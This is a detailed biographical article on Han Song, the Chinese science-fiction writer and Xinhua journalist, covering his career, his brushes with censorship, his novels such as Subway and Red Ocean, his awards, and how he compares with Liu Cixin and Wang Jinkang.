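# Han Song: Xinhua Journalist and Science-Fiction Writer

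## How did Han Song come to write science fiction?

Han Song is a Chinese science-fiction writer and a journalist at Xinhua, China's state news agency, which he joined in 1991. He was born in Chongqing, in south-west China, on 28 August 1965, and belongs to the generation that revived Chinese science fiction in the 1990s. His stories are among that generation's darkest, and editors in China rejected the one that made him well known.

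### The magazines of the "springtime of science"

Han grew up as Chinese science fiction was starting again. None appeared during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), when Mao Zedong's followers persecuted writers and scientists, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an online reference work. In March 1978 the leadership held a National Science Congress and announced that the "springtime of science" had come. Popular-science magazines multiplied, and they printed science fiction because officials thought it a good way to interest young people in science. The encyclopedia counts nearly a thousand titles between 1978 and 1983. One of the new magazines, *Kexue Wenyi* ("Science Literature and Art"), now called *Science Fiction World*, started in Chengdu in 1979 and was printing 220,000 copies an issue by 1981.

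Officials favoured science fiction but expected it to teach science. Xiao Jianheng wrote in an essay of about 1981 that nearly every author of the Mao years had followed the same formula, in which an ignorant child or a curious reporter questions an old professor who has all the answers. Some writers wanted to abandon this approach. Tong Enzheng, a leading author of the boom, held that a story should convey an outlook on life and could use the science as background. His opponents replied that science fiction without scientific content had lost its soul. *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (Zhan 2014), a history of the genre's change of direction in the early 1980s, traces this quarrel over whether science fiction's surname was "science" or "literature".

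In 1983 the Communist Party cut the argument short with a campaign against "spiritual pollution", its term for decadent and ideologically unsound influences in culture. That November the *People's Daily* published an article calling for a clean-up of science fiction too. The charges against the genre included macabre scenes, doubts about the benefits of science, and sex between humans and robots. The campaign ended in 1984, but by then most of the magazines had gone. Market pressure added to the effect of censorship. Lü and Fang (2025) point out in *1991—2006年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究* that periodicals also had to start paying their own way in those years. In 1989 Ye Yonglie, the most productive author of the boom, listed five causes of the collapse, with commercial pressure first and political interference last. He was writing for publication in China, so the order may not mean much.

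*Kexue Wenyi* barely survived. It lost its state funding in 1984 and started again as an independent magazine edited by Yang Xiao, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Kehuan Shijie* entry. It was renamed *Qitan* ("Strange Tales") in 1989 and *Science Fiction World* in 1991, when it printed about 7,000 copies a month. By 1995, it was printing more than 100,000 a month.

The Galaxy Award, now the most prestigious prize in Chinese science fiction, dates from the lean years. According to Science and Technology Daily (2024), the magazine *Kexue Wenyi* planned a story competition around 1985 with another periodical, *Tree of Wisdom*, which folded before anyone had received a prize. *Kexue Wenyi* then ran the award alone. A young writer in the second half of the 1980s therefore had, in practice, one specialist magazine to write for, and that magazine also gave out the prize.

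### The panda story

Han's father worked in news and his mother was a teacher. *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, Kun's set of profiles of Chinese science-fiction writers, describes his childhood in a large staff compound, in a city Han remembers as remote, closed-off and full of military industry. When he was five or six, there was an earthquake, and he ran into the middle of the compound carrying biscuits and water. Han told Kun that most people who grow up in such places become ambitious for the rewards of industry, while a few turn inward and try to reach a distant utopia through imagination. He clearly counts himself among the few. He formed this theory long afterwards, but it fits Kun's observation that most Chinese science-fiction writers come from isolated industrial towns.

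Han's father brought home science magazines, and Han was at middle school when the science-fiction boom began. He read Tong Enzheng's "The Magic Flute of the Snowy Mountains" and Ye Yonglie's *Xiao Lingtong Travels to the Future*, a children's book about future inventions. He learned from Jules Verne how to build an imaginary world. Other writers he has named as influences or favourites include George Orwell, Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov, Charles Baudelaire and several Japanese novelists, above all Kōbō Abe, whose *The Woman in the Dunes* is about a man trapped at the bottom of a sand pit. The influence of Abe and Orwell is easier to recognise in his mature work than that of fiction about space travel.

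Han began to write in 1982, in his last year of lower middle school, because a teacher asked him to. The school wanted entries for a national science-fiction contest, and the teacher had found out that Han was a fan. Han wrote several bleak, odd stories in one go, but the teacher told him they would not do. The proper method, the teacher explained, was to construct a plot in the traditional way and work in a little scientific knowledge. Han was unconvinced but did as he was told, and wrote a story about a spaceship that carries pandas to the Moon.

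The school never sent the story to Beijing, but it won a Chongqing city prize, and a local children's newspaper, the *Hongyan Shaonian Bao*, printed it as "Panda Yuyu". The prize was a parcel of science-fiction books, including H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, Asimov's *I, Robot* and a foreign novel about supernatural powers. Unlike his obedient prize-winning story, these books were as strange as the writing his teacher had just corrected, and they expressed concern about society and humanity's place in the cosmos. Han has traced his path into writing to them.

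### Wuhan, and the first words on the Moon

Han studied English and then journalism at Wuhan University, in central China, from 1984 to 1991. Sources disagree on the name of his second degree. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Han Song* entry says he graduated as a Master of Laws. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Han Song* page lists a bachelor's degree in English and a master's in journalism, and the editor's introduction to Han's speech *Han Song: Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like* also lists the master's in journalism. These may well be the same degree, with journalism as the subject and law as the formal title, but none of the three sources explains the difference. Journalism is the safer description of what he studied.

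He started to write in earnest at Wuhan. In "The First Sentence", his first story in *Kexue Wenyi*, Chinese astronauts land on the Moon, and the first thing they say is that they have come to do business. The joke depends on when it was written, because China's market economy was still small in the mid-1980s and the space stories of the boom had been about patriotic scientists and national revival. By one account, no other Chinese science-fiction writer of the time had built a story of space exploration around commerce.

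That account comes from Loïc Aloisio, who translates Han into French and has interviewed him. Aloisio dates the story to 1985, when Han was twenty, while Kun dates it to 1987. The earlier date is better supported because Aloisio's chronology is much more detailed and Kun's has errors elsewhere, as the history of "Cosmic Tombstones" will show. Checking the magazine's back issues would settle the date.

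Han wrote more stories and received Galaxy Awards in 1988 and 1991. Partial lists of winners name Tan Xiaoke and Tan Li as the first-prize winners in those two rounds, so Han probably placed lower. Even so, the field's only major magazine had recognized his work twice before he had a job.

### "Cosmic Tombstones"

The story that changed his prospects takes place in a distant future when humanity has spread far into the galaxy. Archaeologists travel through space to study gravestones on other worlds. According to Kun's summary, the graves are connected to a conspiracy that could destroy mankind. Fiction of the boom had generally presented space travel as a promise of national greatness, but this story shows the graves it left behind.

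Han was proud of the story, but *Science Fiction World* rejected it. He learned why in 1991, when the magazine helped host the annual meeting of World SF, an international association of science-fiction professionals. *浅析中国第一份科幻爱好者刊物《星云》（一）* (Yang, 2022), a study of China's first science-fiction fanzine, dates the meeting to 20–25 May in Chengdu. The editors used the meeting and the presentation of the Galaxy Awards to talk to their promising young author. Although they were giving him a prize, Yang Xiao and her fellow editor Tan Kai reprimanded him. They told him that his recent work was on the wrong road and that they had rejected so many of his manuscripts because they were strange and gloomy. The schoolteacher had given the same verdict in 1982.

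The magazine's editors had reasons beyond taste to leave "Cosmic Tombstones" unpublished, even if they admired it. A few years earlier the state press had called macabre science fiction a form of pollution, and the magazine now sold only 7,000 copies a month. Yang quotes a maxim that the writer Xing He attributed to the editors in 1993: survive first, and only then try to grow.

Han listened politely and changed nothing. He sent his work to Lü Yingzhong, a science-fiction author from Taiwan, who particularly liked "Cosmic Tombstones" and took it home to get it published. *Huanxiang* ("Mirage"), a Taiwanese science-fiction magazine, printed the story and in 1991 gave it first prize in its literary competition. The prize was nearly 100,000 Taiwan dollars, or about 25,000 yuan. By comparison, Kun's profile of Liu Cixin, later the author of the *Three-Body* trilogy, puts his wages as a young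 power-plant programmer in 1989 at 800 yuan a month. At that rate Han, who had only just graduated, had won more than two and a half years' pay with one rejected story. Aloisio credits the episode with an enormous influence on the rest of Han's life, understandably, since two sets of mentors had told him to write differently and he had won by ignoring them.

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the story was unavailable in the People's Republic for ten years, "reputedly because of its dark tone". The "reputedly" is overcautious, given what the editors told Han to his face. The ten years are harder to reconcile with the encyclopedia's own checklist, which includes a collection called *Yuzhou Mubei*, the story's Chinese title, from a Beijing publisher in 1998. If the title story was in that book, the gap was seven years. *Science Fiction World* eventually printed the story too,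 after a new group of editors had taken an interest in Han. One of them, Yao Haijun, had joined the magazine by early 1998, so the editors probably didn't change their minds before then. Ten years may be about how long the magazine refused to print the story.

"Cosmic Tombstones" appeared in *Huanxiang* in 1991, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Several reference pages wrongly date it to 1981, including Comma Press' *Han Song* page, which lists it as a short-story collection published in *Huanxiang* that year, followed by a ten-year wait for a mainland edition. In 1981 Han was fifteen or sixteen and had not yet written the panda story. The refusal, the meeting in Chengdu, Lü's help and the prize money for a new graduate all date from around 1991. Somebody probably took 1991 for the end of the ten-year wait, rather than the beginning, and counted back to 1981.

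Kun also makes the separate error of confusing the story with the book. The 1991 prize in Taiwan went to a single story, but Kun attributes it to a collection that came out seven years later.

### What 1989 changed

Han was a student in Wuhan in the spring of 1989, and he joined the marches there when demonstrations for political reform spread from Beijing across the country. On the night of 3–4 June, the army fired on unarmed protesters in the capital. Aloisio, drawing on an interview in Beijing in May 2018, considers this the turning point in Han's writing. According to Aloisio, Han realised that he could no longer express his discontent in the street, and from then on he used science fiction as a manifesto and an outlet for his anger at the society around him.

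Han puts it more mildly in an e-mail to Aloisio. He thinks that the crackdown "may have directly or indirectly" led to the flourishing of science fiction in the 1990s, and that the disillusionment it brought shows "more or less" in his own work. This sounds closer to a mood than to a deliberate manifesto. We can't tell from an interview whether he chose milder words out of caution, since he works for the state and the subject is taboo in China, or because they accurately describe how these things felt.

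Interviews are good evidence that Han marched and that he now regards 1989 as important to his fiction. They are much weaker evidence of what motivated him at twenty-three, nearly thirty years earlier. His style predates 1989. The entries his teacher rejected in 1982 were already desolate and strange, and "The First Sentence" already mocked national glory. The events of 1989 may have given him a purpose for writing this way, and a reason to continue when the editors in Chengdu advised him to stop.

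"Cosmic Tombstones" could be an elegy for the people killed in June 1989, but so far that is only a reader's inference. The story is about graves and a hidden crime, and it appeared in print two years after the killings. But Han mentions no particular story in the e-mail, and he may have written this one before the killings, since the only firm evidence of its date is that the editors had rejected it by May 1991.

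The literary scholar Song Mingwei partly supports Han's remark about the genre as a whole. Song writes about the "new wave", the critics' name for the darker and more experimental Chinese science fiction that appeared from about 1989. He attributes its rise partly to the failure of the intellectuals' shared idealism that year, along with the freedom to publish on the internet and the mainstream realist novel's loss of touch with reality. The sales of *Science Fiction World* suggest commercial causes as well. The magazine needed paying readers, and its sales rose sharply from 1993, after Deng Xiaoping had restarted market reform. Disillusionment helps to explain why Han and others wrote as they did in the 1990s, but it is less useful for explaining why so many people bought the magazine.

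## What has he done at Xinhua, and how does the job bear on his fiction?

### From foreign affairs to senior editor

In 1991, the year he won his prize in Taiwan, Han took Xinhua's entrance examination and joined the agency as a foreign affairs reporter. Xinhua's journalists also write confidential bulletins for officials, so they often learn things that never reach the public. According to Aloisio, Han wrote and edited Xinhua reports on politics, the economy, society, culture and science.

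Han later moved to *Oriental Outlook*, the state-owned news weekly, where he covered social and cultural change. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's page lists his posts there as Associate Editor and Managing Editor. He had probably left the magazine by about 2012. The page is undated, but the latest book it mentions came out that year, and it puts the magazine job in the past tense and describes Han as "currently a deputy department head" at Xinhua. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, updated in April 2025, still refers to his "continued position" at a high-profile publication, which seems out of date.

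The most recent descriptions of Han's job date from 2023. A former Xinhua colleague calls him a "widely-respected senior editor" at the agency in the introduction to Han's translated speech. In a September review of Han's novel *Hospital*, Song Mingwei (2023) calls him a senior journalist there but gives no department. "Senior editor" is a professional grade in Chinese journalism, so Han may have held it alongside a management post. He turned sixty in August 2025, an age at which many men in Chinese state employment retire, but no source confirms whether he has retired.

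The state has treated him well. According to Aloisio, Han receives or has received the State Council's special allowance, a reward of 20,000 yuan for specialists who have made significant contributions. He has sat on the editorial board of a magazine about the Chinese army, and he belongs to the Chinese Writers Association. Simon & Schuster's author page lists him as chairman of the science-fiction section of the Chinese Science Writers Association. These honours do not fit easily with the common picture of Han as a banned author.

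### Demonization, clones, a wild man and ghosts

In 1996 Han contributed to his best-known work of non-fiction, *Behind the Demonization of China*, a polemic arguing that the American media systematically present China as a villain. Its first two named authors were Li Xiguang, also a Xinhua journalist, and Liu Kang, a scholar then teaching in the United States. Aloisio credits the book with making *yaomohua*, "demonization", a popular word in China. Han was one of several contributors, so the book is better evidence of whom he worked with in 1996 than of his exact opinions.

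*Artificial Humans*, also known in English as *Can We Clone Humans?*, followed in 1997, the year scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the cloned sheep. Paper Republic, a database of Chinese literature in translation, lists the book as a novel about clones, but Aloisio and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction both describe it as collected journalism. Both also say some of the articles came from *Oriental Outlook*, which can't be right, since that magazine started in 2003. Han must have written them for someone else, most likely another Xinhua publication.

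He also reported on stranger subjects, joining an investigation of the "wild man" of Shennongjia, a large ape-like creature that supposedly lives in the forests of north-west Hubei. Several expeditions have looked for it since 1949, but none has found solid evidence. In 2002 a Chengdu publisher issued his field investigation of ghosts, a work of literary reportage on supposedly supernatural events.

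These assignments resemble his fiction. Aloisio observes that Han likes to put a mysterious image at the centre of a story and then leave it unexplained, or offer an explanation and soon cast doubt on it. A reporter who goes looking for the wild man is likewise left with no explanation or a doubtful one. Han's narrators also tend to leave documents behind. His first novel, about China's supremacy over a ruined America in 2066, takes the form of a travel diary, and the second half of "Cosmic Tombstones" is a letter found in the last tomb-builder's own grave. Aloisio does not trace these habits to journalism, and many novelists who never worked for a news agency share them, but they would come easily to a man who spent his days compiling other people's testimony.

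### News by day, fiction by night

Han told an interviewer in July 2015 that he writes news copy by day and novels in the evening. He added that this might also mean that what he could not put into the news copy goes into the novels at night. Aloisio says instead that Han gets up before sunrise to write. Han may have done both at different times. Either way, he has had to fit his fiction around the job, and Aloisio names only one book, the 2015 story collection *The Soloist*, as written in daylight.

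The remark about leftover material has become the standard account of his career. PEN, the writers' organisation, describes a man "whose job forces him to observe much and say little", and Paper Republic uses nearly the same words. One probably borrowed from the other, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Cigarini (2018), in *Science Fiction and the Avant-Garde Spirit*, introduces her interview with Han by saying that he draws on his daily experience as a journalist for his stories.

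Han's own comments explain how the job affects his fiction. In 2010 he told Chen Qiufan, a younger science-fiction writer, that it let him hear many strange rumours and showed him how much science fiction there was in real life. It also made some of his stories hard to follow, because they started from something he knew and his readers did not. Readers complained that his stories were obscure, and he said he was sorry he had not given them the background. In 2020 he told Aloisio that his work had brought him into contact with people and events so frightening that he could not write about them in full.

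"Regenerated Bricks" shows how Han uses public events. The May 2008 earthquake in Sichuan killed almost 70,000 people, and afterwards the architect Liu Jiakun made building bricks out of the rubble. In Han's story an architect does the same, but his bricks also contain the remains of the dead. The narrator works partly from the architect's notebook, much as a reporter would. Han adds only a little to a hopeful news story about reconstruction, but the addition raises the question of what a recovering country builds on.

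He still collected such material decades after joining Xinhua. In a January 2022 speech, he listed recent events he had found unbelievable, including a deadly subway flood in a provincial capital and a marathon where runners froze to death. He named neither place, but he was plainly referring to the 2021 disasters in Zhengzhou and Gansu.

### Has China banned most of his work?

The Los Angeles Times' *Cultural Exchange* (March 2012) reported that China had banned the majority of Han's novels. Other publications have repeated the claim, but it is wrong, at least for the novels that can be identified. The same article notes that a revised edition of his first novel had come out that January. Song counts eight major novels between 2000 and 2018. Mainland publishers had issued the first three by the time of the article: one in Harbin published the America novel, and two in Shanghai published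 *Red Ocean* and *Subway*. Two sequels to *Subway* followed in 2012 and 2013, which would be unlikely if the authorities had just banned the original. Shanghai Literature and Art Publishing House then published all three *Hospital* novels.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction makes a softer claim, that many of his works run into trouble with the censor and "soon vanish from bookshelves". But its checklist names mainland publishers for at least twelve of his books, including non-fiction, and the entry does not identify any that officials withdrew. Books can also disappear from shops because a small printing sells out. The collection *Yuzhou Mubei*, named after the story that had been too gloomy for *Science Fiction World*, is particularly hard to reconcile with the image of an outlaw, because it was published in 1998 by his employer's own press, Xinhua Publishing House.

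The newspaper's reporter may have been counting manuscripts. Song writes that Han has published only part of what he has written, and Aloisio says many texts exist only as Word files on Han's computer because he knows no censor would approve them. Han e-mails them to scholars and translators who ask. Aloisio received several, including "The SARS Survivors' Club", "Tibet" and "Salinger and the North Koreans". The last has since appeared in English in *Broken Stars*, an anthology by the translator and novelist Ken Liu. Nobody has published a count of these files. Censorship may also not be the only reason Han has so many unpublished manuscripts, since he describes writing as a compulsion.

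Censorship also affects him in less visible ways. In a 2009 interview he named it as one of the two main obstacles to publishing in mainland China. He has compared the gap between foreign and Chinese science fiction to the gap between Google and Baidu, China's leading search engine. Chinese authors can still write well, he said, but they may start by working out what they must leave out to get published. A list of banned books would not show these omissions, or changes made to a book before publication. Song says that the English translation of *Hospital* combines several of Han's drafts and is "even more definitive" than the Chinese original, though he does not say whether censorship accounts for the differences.

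In 2017 the authorities interfered with Han directly. His account on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, lost all its content, and for several weeks nobody, including Han, could open it. Aloisio cites a post of 19 October, the day after the Communist Party opened its five-yearly congress, when censors are usually strictest. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that Han's professional standing allows him to shrug off the disappearance of his books, and it may well help, but it did not protect his Weibo account.

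### The country that works in its sleep

The clearest case of a forbidden work is the short story "My Homeland Does Not Dream", in which the Chinese state drugs its people so that they go on working in their sleep and keep economic growth on target. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the drugs also remove memories of atrocities. Aloisio quotes a scene in which the wife of the main character, Xiao Ji, looks at him without seeming to recognise him, and her gaze slides away like a dead fish. Through this premise, Han questions who does the work behind the growth figures that officials take pride in, and whether those people ever agreed to it.

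Accounts of the story's publication conflict. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that *Zhongguo Kexue* ("Chinese Science") printed it in 2007 and that it was soon banned. Aloisio says that it met official censorship and circulates only online, as *samizdat*, the Soviet-era term for writing that people pass around without permission. Aloisio's account is more reliable because he translated the story and asked Han about it. Han replied by e-mail that it could not possibly be published openly, since it criticises reality and satirises the country. "It's politics," he wrote. The Encyclopedia's account is also doubtful because the best-known periodical called *Zhongguo Kexue* is an academic research journal, which is unlikely to print a satire about drugged workers. The story may have appeared online in 2007 and been credited to the magazine by mistake.

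The story has been published openly abroad. Aloisio published a French version, *Ma Patrie ne rêve pas* (2016), in a journal issue on censorship in Asia, with a subtitle describing the story as politically incorrect. An English version, "My Country Does Not Dream", is in the collection *A Primer to Han Song*, according to the Big Sky Library's bibliography.

Readers today may take the story's title as a jab at the "Chinese dream", Xi Jinping's slogan of national revival. Zhang (2017), in *Contre-fiction politique*, reads Han and Liu Cixin as writers of political counter-fiction that takes apart the official account of that dream. That reading fits the story now, but Han cannot have originally intended it, because Xi launched the slogan in November 2012, eight months after the Los Angeles Times had described the plot.

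In *La science-fiction comme allégorie du massacre de la place Tian'anmen*, Aloisio (2023) interprets Han's story "The Dark Chamber" as an allegory of the killings of June 1989. Although that subject is taboo, the story appeared legally in a collection from Shanghai People's Publishing House. If Aloisio is right, Han could write about the killings as long as he disguised them, while a story that mocked growth targets with little disguise could not be published. The obscurity that annoys his readers would then help him get published. But a censor may have approved "The Dark Chamber" because he saw no allegory in it. If only a specialist can find the allegory, the story's publication is weak evidence of official tolerance.

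### Nationalist or dissident?

In March 2011 *China Daily*, a state-owned English-language newspaper, reported that Han considered himself a "staunch nationalist at heart". According to the paper, he complained that China was trying to Westernise too fast and that such rapid development did not suit Asian values. Foreign critics generally take the opposite view of him. Song calls him "more subversive than any Chinese SF writer working today", and ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China* describes the more literary Chinese science fiction, including Han's, as a Trojan horse for truths about the country.

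A state newspaper with foreign readers has reasons to prefer a patriotic Han, and critics abroad have reasons to prefer a rebellious one. His nationalism is at least partly sincere. He helped to write *Behind the Demonization of China* fifteen years before the *China Daily* interview, and he told the Los Angeles Times with some feeling that Americans had laughed at his picture of their country's collapse. His criticism of China is just as easy to document, and he has published some of it openly. In *Manifesto for the Imagination*, a book of essays published in Chengdu in 1999, he blames political pressure for China's lack of imagination. He jokes that the right half of the brain is supposed to do the imagining, but the Chinese spent so many years opposing rightists that many still don't dare to use it. He also asks why imagination needs so much planning in a country that already plans its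 production, publishing and films.

He returned to the subject in a blog post of 13 December 2017, the national day of remembrance for the Nanjing massacre. Science fiction, he wrote, should preserve the memory of massacres that people no longer mention. He gave examples from imperial history and added that some more recent massacres were quickly being forgotten. He did not name these, but Aloisio takes this as a reference to the Cultural Revolution and to 1989.

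A writer can be a nationalist and still criticize the state. Han has said that China developed as much in thirty years as the West did in three hundred, but skipped the artistic and literary renaissance that should have come first. He is complaining as a patriot, but also attacking the people who set that pace. "Dissident" describes him less accurately than "nationalist" does, since it usually means someone who openly opposes the government, and Han has spent his career inside one of its institutions. Ken Liu considers all of Han's stories intensely political but thinks that their layers of allegory leave the message largely up to the reader. That is true of the novels, which mock both America and China. "My Homeland Does Not Dream" leaves much less room for interpretation, and it is the one Han says he could never publish in China.

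## Which books and awards made his name, and how does he compare with Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang?

Han made his name in China with books that got past the censors, above all *Red Ocean* and the *Subway* trilogy, though many readers could not follow these books.

### A red sea and a train that never stops

*Red Ocean* (2004) is set in a far future in which humans have re-engineered themselves to live under water. The sea has turned red, and the undersea tribes hunt and eat one another. Han begins among the tribes, works back to the disaster that drove people off the land, and ends with episodes from imperial China. He presents these episodes as "our future", so they suggest at most that history runs in a circle and don't explain the first part.

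Kun quotes Wu Yan, whom Science and Technology Daily credits with China's first university course on science fiction, as saying that Han sets up hypothetical conditions and builds a self-contained, "super-realist" world out of them. Science is not prominent in that world, according to Wu, but it never loses touch with reality. Wu was describing Han's fiction in general, and *Red Ocean* is a good example, since the genetic engineering matters much less than the society that results from it.

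*Subway* is easier to get into. Kun dates it to 2010 and Song, in a 2016 essay on the poetics of the new wave, to 2011, so it probably came out around the turn of the year. It consists of five linked novellas. In the first, "The Last Train", a minor official called Lao Wang catches the last train home and it doesn't stop. The other passengers seem to be asleep or dead. When he tries to shake one awake, his hand passes through the body. Later he sees dwarfs packing the sleepers into glass bottles and carrying them off down the tunnel. He gets back to the surface, but nobody believes him, and life goes on as usual until he ends up in a bottle too. The story has some basis in fact. Song explains that planners first intended Beijing's subway as a military shelter in case of nuclear war, and that one of its oldest lines is a loop, on which a train could in theory run for ever.

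The setting then grows from one train to the whole universe. In the second novella, passengers crammed into another endless train evolve into new species and reach a platform several light years away, which turns out to be an illusion created by an indescribable brain. In the third, investigators enter the ruined tunnels and learn that the accidents are part of a programme of "cosmicisation", the successor to globalisation. The government running it is really an interplanetary company. In the fourth, the survivors' descendants try to return to the surface and find that highly evolved rats have taken it over. In the last, colonists on an asteroid send a boy and a girl to Earth to find out why human civilisation died, and the boy discovers that nothing exists.

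*Subway* is harder to follow than any summary suggests. Song admires the book, but he says that readers have trouble working out even the basic plot, and none of the characters learns for certain what happened in the subway. In the last three novellas, Han sometimes replaces continuous narrative with a mass of sensations. Acid rain full of industrial dye falls day and night and is considered the city's trendiest art. Cars run on coal stoves, and rich people have artificial gills in their cheeks. The city is called S, after its motto, "submit, sustain, survive, succumb". Song takes it to be Shanghai, where Han worked for years, though it may also allude to the S-town of Lu Xun, the founder of modern Chinese fiction.

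Song defends the confusion as part of the book's meaning. Readers get as lost as the people in the tunnels, and so share the feeling of living through something nobody can explain. A critic could defend almost any confusing book this way, but "The Last Train" is a tight, frightening ghost story, so Han can clearly write a plot when he wants to.

Two sequels, *High-Speed Rail* (2012) and *Orbits* (2013), complete the trilogy. The Chinese title of *Orbits*, *Guidao*, means both a railway track and the path of a planet. Han explained his interest in trains in the preface to *Subway*, writing that the nation that built the Great Wall had now built one of the world's leading rail networks, and that the subway had become a focus for Chinese people's feelings, desires and fate. The year before *High-Speed Rail* came out, two trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed forty people and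 damaged national pride in the trains.

### How the critics found him

Han's first readers were science-fiction fans, and complaints about his work often came from them. Literary critics ignored him and the rest of the genre until summer 2010, when Fudan University in Shanghai and Harvard held a conference on the literature of the new century. The organisers invited Han and a younger writer, Fei Dao. In an interview with The Wire China, Song remembers them as the "awkward outsiders" among celebrities such as Mo Yan and Yu Hua. Fei Dao compared science fiction to a lonely army hiding in the wilderness, which might one day charge out and change everything, or might die there unnoticed.

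According to Song, this was the first time that literary scholars took notice of contemporary Chinese science fiction. By the end of 2011, at least five literary journals had published criticism of it. *Subway* appeared during this period and probably owes some of its reputation to the timing. It suited critics who knew Franz Kafka better than Arthur C. Clarke, and its cover advertised Han as "Kafka in an electronic cage".

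Fei Dao is the pen name of Jia Liyuan, then a doctoral student at Tsinghua University and later one of Han's main interpreters. He calls the world of Han's fiction *guimei Zhongguo*, which has appeared in English, in ChinaFile and elsewhere, as "Gloomy China", though "Ghostly China" would be closer. Jia sees something old and sinister surviving beneath the new railways and towers, which fairly describes what Lao Wang finds on the last train. Jia is hardly a neutral judge, though. Kun, who met the two men together, introduces him as the "younger version of Han Song".

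Scholars abroad have since studied Han's work. In the doctoral thesis *Les Mémoires hérétiques*, Aloisio (2020) reads his fiction as testimony to events that official history leaves out. In *I hope they really evolve into a different species from us*, Suoranta examines "Submarines", a 2014 story about migrant workers who live in submarines on the Yangtze. Suoranta argues that the story challenges the popular idea of a "return to nature" and connects environmental damage with class.

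### Did he win six Galaxy Awards?

Fantastic Fiction, a bibliographic website, lists Han as a six-time winner of the Galaxy Award but doesn't name the six awards. Aloisio names four: the awards of 1988 and 1991, one for "Abyss", and a readers' prize for "Waters Under Heaven". File 770's *China’s Galaxy Awards at 25* adds a fifth, for "Age of the Elderly", one of three winners for best short story at the 25th awards. These were probably the awards of 2014, since the prize is annual and Locus' *2018 Galaxy Awards* (2018) dates the 29th to 23 November 2018. *Exorcism*, the second *Hospital* novel, won best original book at the 29th awards. The evidence for this sixth award is the weakest because it comes from an unofficial list of winners.

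Six is therefore the correct count if the readers' prize is included. Han may have won a seventh, since the lists are incomplete and at least one omits "Age of the Elderly".

Fantastic Fiction describes Han as a repeat winner of the Xingyun Award, which the writers and editors Dong Renwei, Yao Haijun and Wu Yan founded in 2010. "Regenerated Bricks", his story about the earthquake rubble, is the work usually named, but no list of winners confirms the year or the category. Future Science Fiction Digest, an American magazine, also credits him with the Jingdong Literary Prize but doesn't name the winning work.

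In June 2026, the Science Fiction Awards Database listed three nominations for Han abroad and no wins. One was for a Hugo, the genre's best-known international award, in 2024. Chinese fans probably supplied many of the nominating votes, because members of the previous year's World Science Fiction Convention can nominate for the Hugos, and the 2023 convention met in Chengdu. The other two nominations were for the Seiun Award, which Japanese fans give to work published in Japan.

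In November 2024 he received a career award. Locus' *2024 Fishing Fortress Awards Winners* (2024) lists him as that year's "Sci-Fi Master". The award is named after a medieval fortress near Chongqing, his home city.

| Year | Honour | Work | Category or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Galaxy Award | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| 1991 | Galaxy Award | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| 1991 | *Huanxiang* competition, Taiwan | "Cosmic Tombstones" | First prize |
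| Unconfirmed | Galaxy Award | "Abyss" | Unidentified |
| Unconfirmed | Galaxy Award | "Waters Under Heaven" | Readers' prize |
| 2014 (probably) | Galaxy Award | "Age of the Elderly" | Best short story, with two others |
| 2018 | Galaxy Award | *Exorcism* | Best original book |
| Unconfirmed | Xingyun Award | "Regenerated Bricks" | Unconfirmed |
| Unconfirmed | Jingdong Literary Prize | Unidentified | Unidentified |
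| Unconfirmed | State Council special allowance | Career | Payment to specialists |
| 2024 | Hugo Award | "Answerless Journey" | Short story, nomination |
| 2024 | Fishing Fortress Award | Career | Sci-Fi Master Achievement |
| 2025 | Seiun Award | *Hospital* | Translated novel, nomination |
| 2026 (probably) | Seiun Award | "Security Check" | Translated story, nomination |

Han also holds offices in the science-fiction world, the best documented being his chairmanship of the 15th Xingyun Awards. In his speech there on 18 May 2024, he said that Chinese science fiction had always kept pace with the nation's rejuvenation and modernisation, according to Science and Technology Daily. The statement bears little resemblance to his writing in *Subway*.

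Future Fiction, his Italian publisher, also lists his post at the Chinese Science Writers Association, but calls the association the "Folk Science Writers' Association", surely a mistranslation. Everand, an e-book service, lists him as president of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association. This is plausible, because that association compiled a volume of his stories in 2012, but it needs a better source.

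### Three generals or four kings?

Critics often group Han with Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang. Song traces the English label "Big Three" to his own 2013 article in *Science Fiction Studies*, and "Three Generals" to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on China. A Chinese grouping, the "Four Heavenly Kings", adds He Xi, a Chengdu writer born in 1971 who is a common fourth name. It isn't clear which grouping came first.

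Han belongs with Liu and Wang in the usual group of three because critics value him and because he writes so differently from the other two. Galaxy Award counts alone would not produce that group. Wang has won the award twenty times, according to *Wang Jinkang reflects on 30 years shaping Chinese sci-fi*, Zhang Rui's (2026) report on a symposium held in Beijing that September. He Xi, who is outside the group, has won it fifteen times and Liu at least nine. Han has by far the fewest wins of the four.

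Wang was born in 1948, Liu in 1963 and Han in 1965, and they started writing in the reverse order. Han began in 1982 because a teacher asked him to. Liu, a computer engineer at a power plant in Shanxi, told Kun that he decided to write science fiction in 1989, after losing a month's wages in one night of cards and mahjong. He thought that if he couldn't earn money in the evenings, he should at least stop losing it. Wang designed heavy trucks for oilfields and made up bedtime stories for his ten-year-old son. He was 45 when the boy encouraged him to send one to *Science Fiction World*.

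At the symposium, Liu said that he belonged to a generation of writers who grew up reading Wang. This was generous, since Liu was about thirty when Wang's first story came out. The November 2026 tribute in People's Daily repeats critics' description of Wang as the "earth" of science fiction. The writer Zhao Haihong calls him the genre's "sage" and notes that he has both young and adult readers.

### What kind of science fiction?

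Liu is usually classed as a writer of "hard" science fiction, in which technology and scientific conjecture drive the plot, and Han as a writer of "soft" science fiction, which is more interested in politics, psychology and philosophy. Wang drew a similar distinction in 2011, when he proposed the term "core science fiction" for work in which science itself is a source of beauty and the reasoning is sound. In an April 2023 essay in Science and Technology Daily, he placed most of his own work in this category, along with most of Liu's and He Xi's, but left out most of Han's. He insisted that this was not a judgement of quality, and he also left out *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Slaughterhouse-Five*.

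Wang and Han also differ in mood. Wang told the symposium that his writing has a sombre undertone but always leaves room for hope, whereas Han leaves none for the boy at the end of *Subway*.

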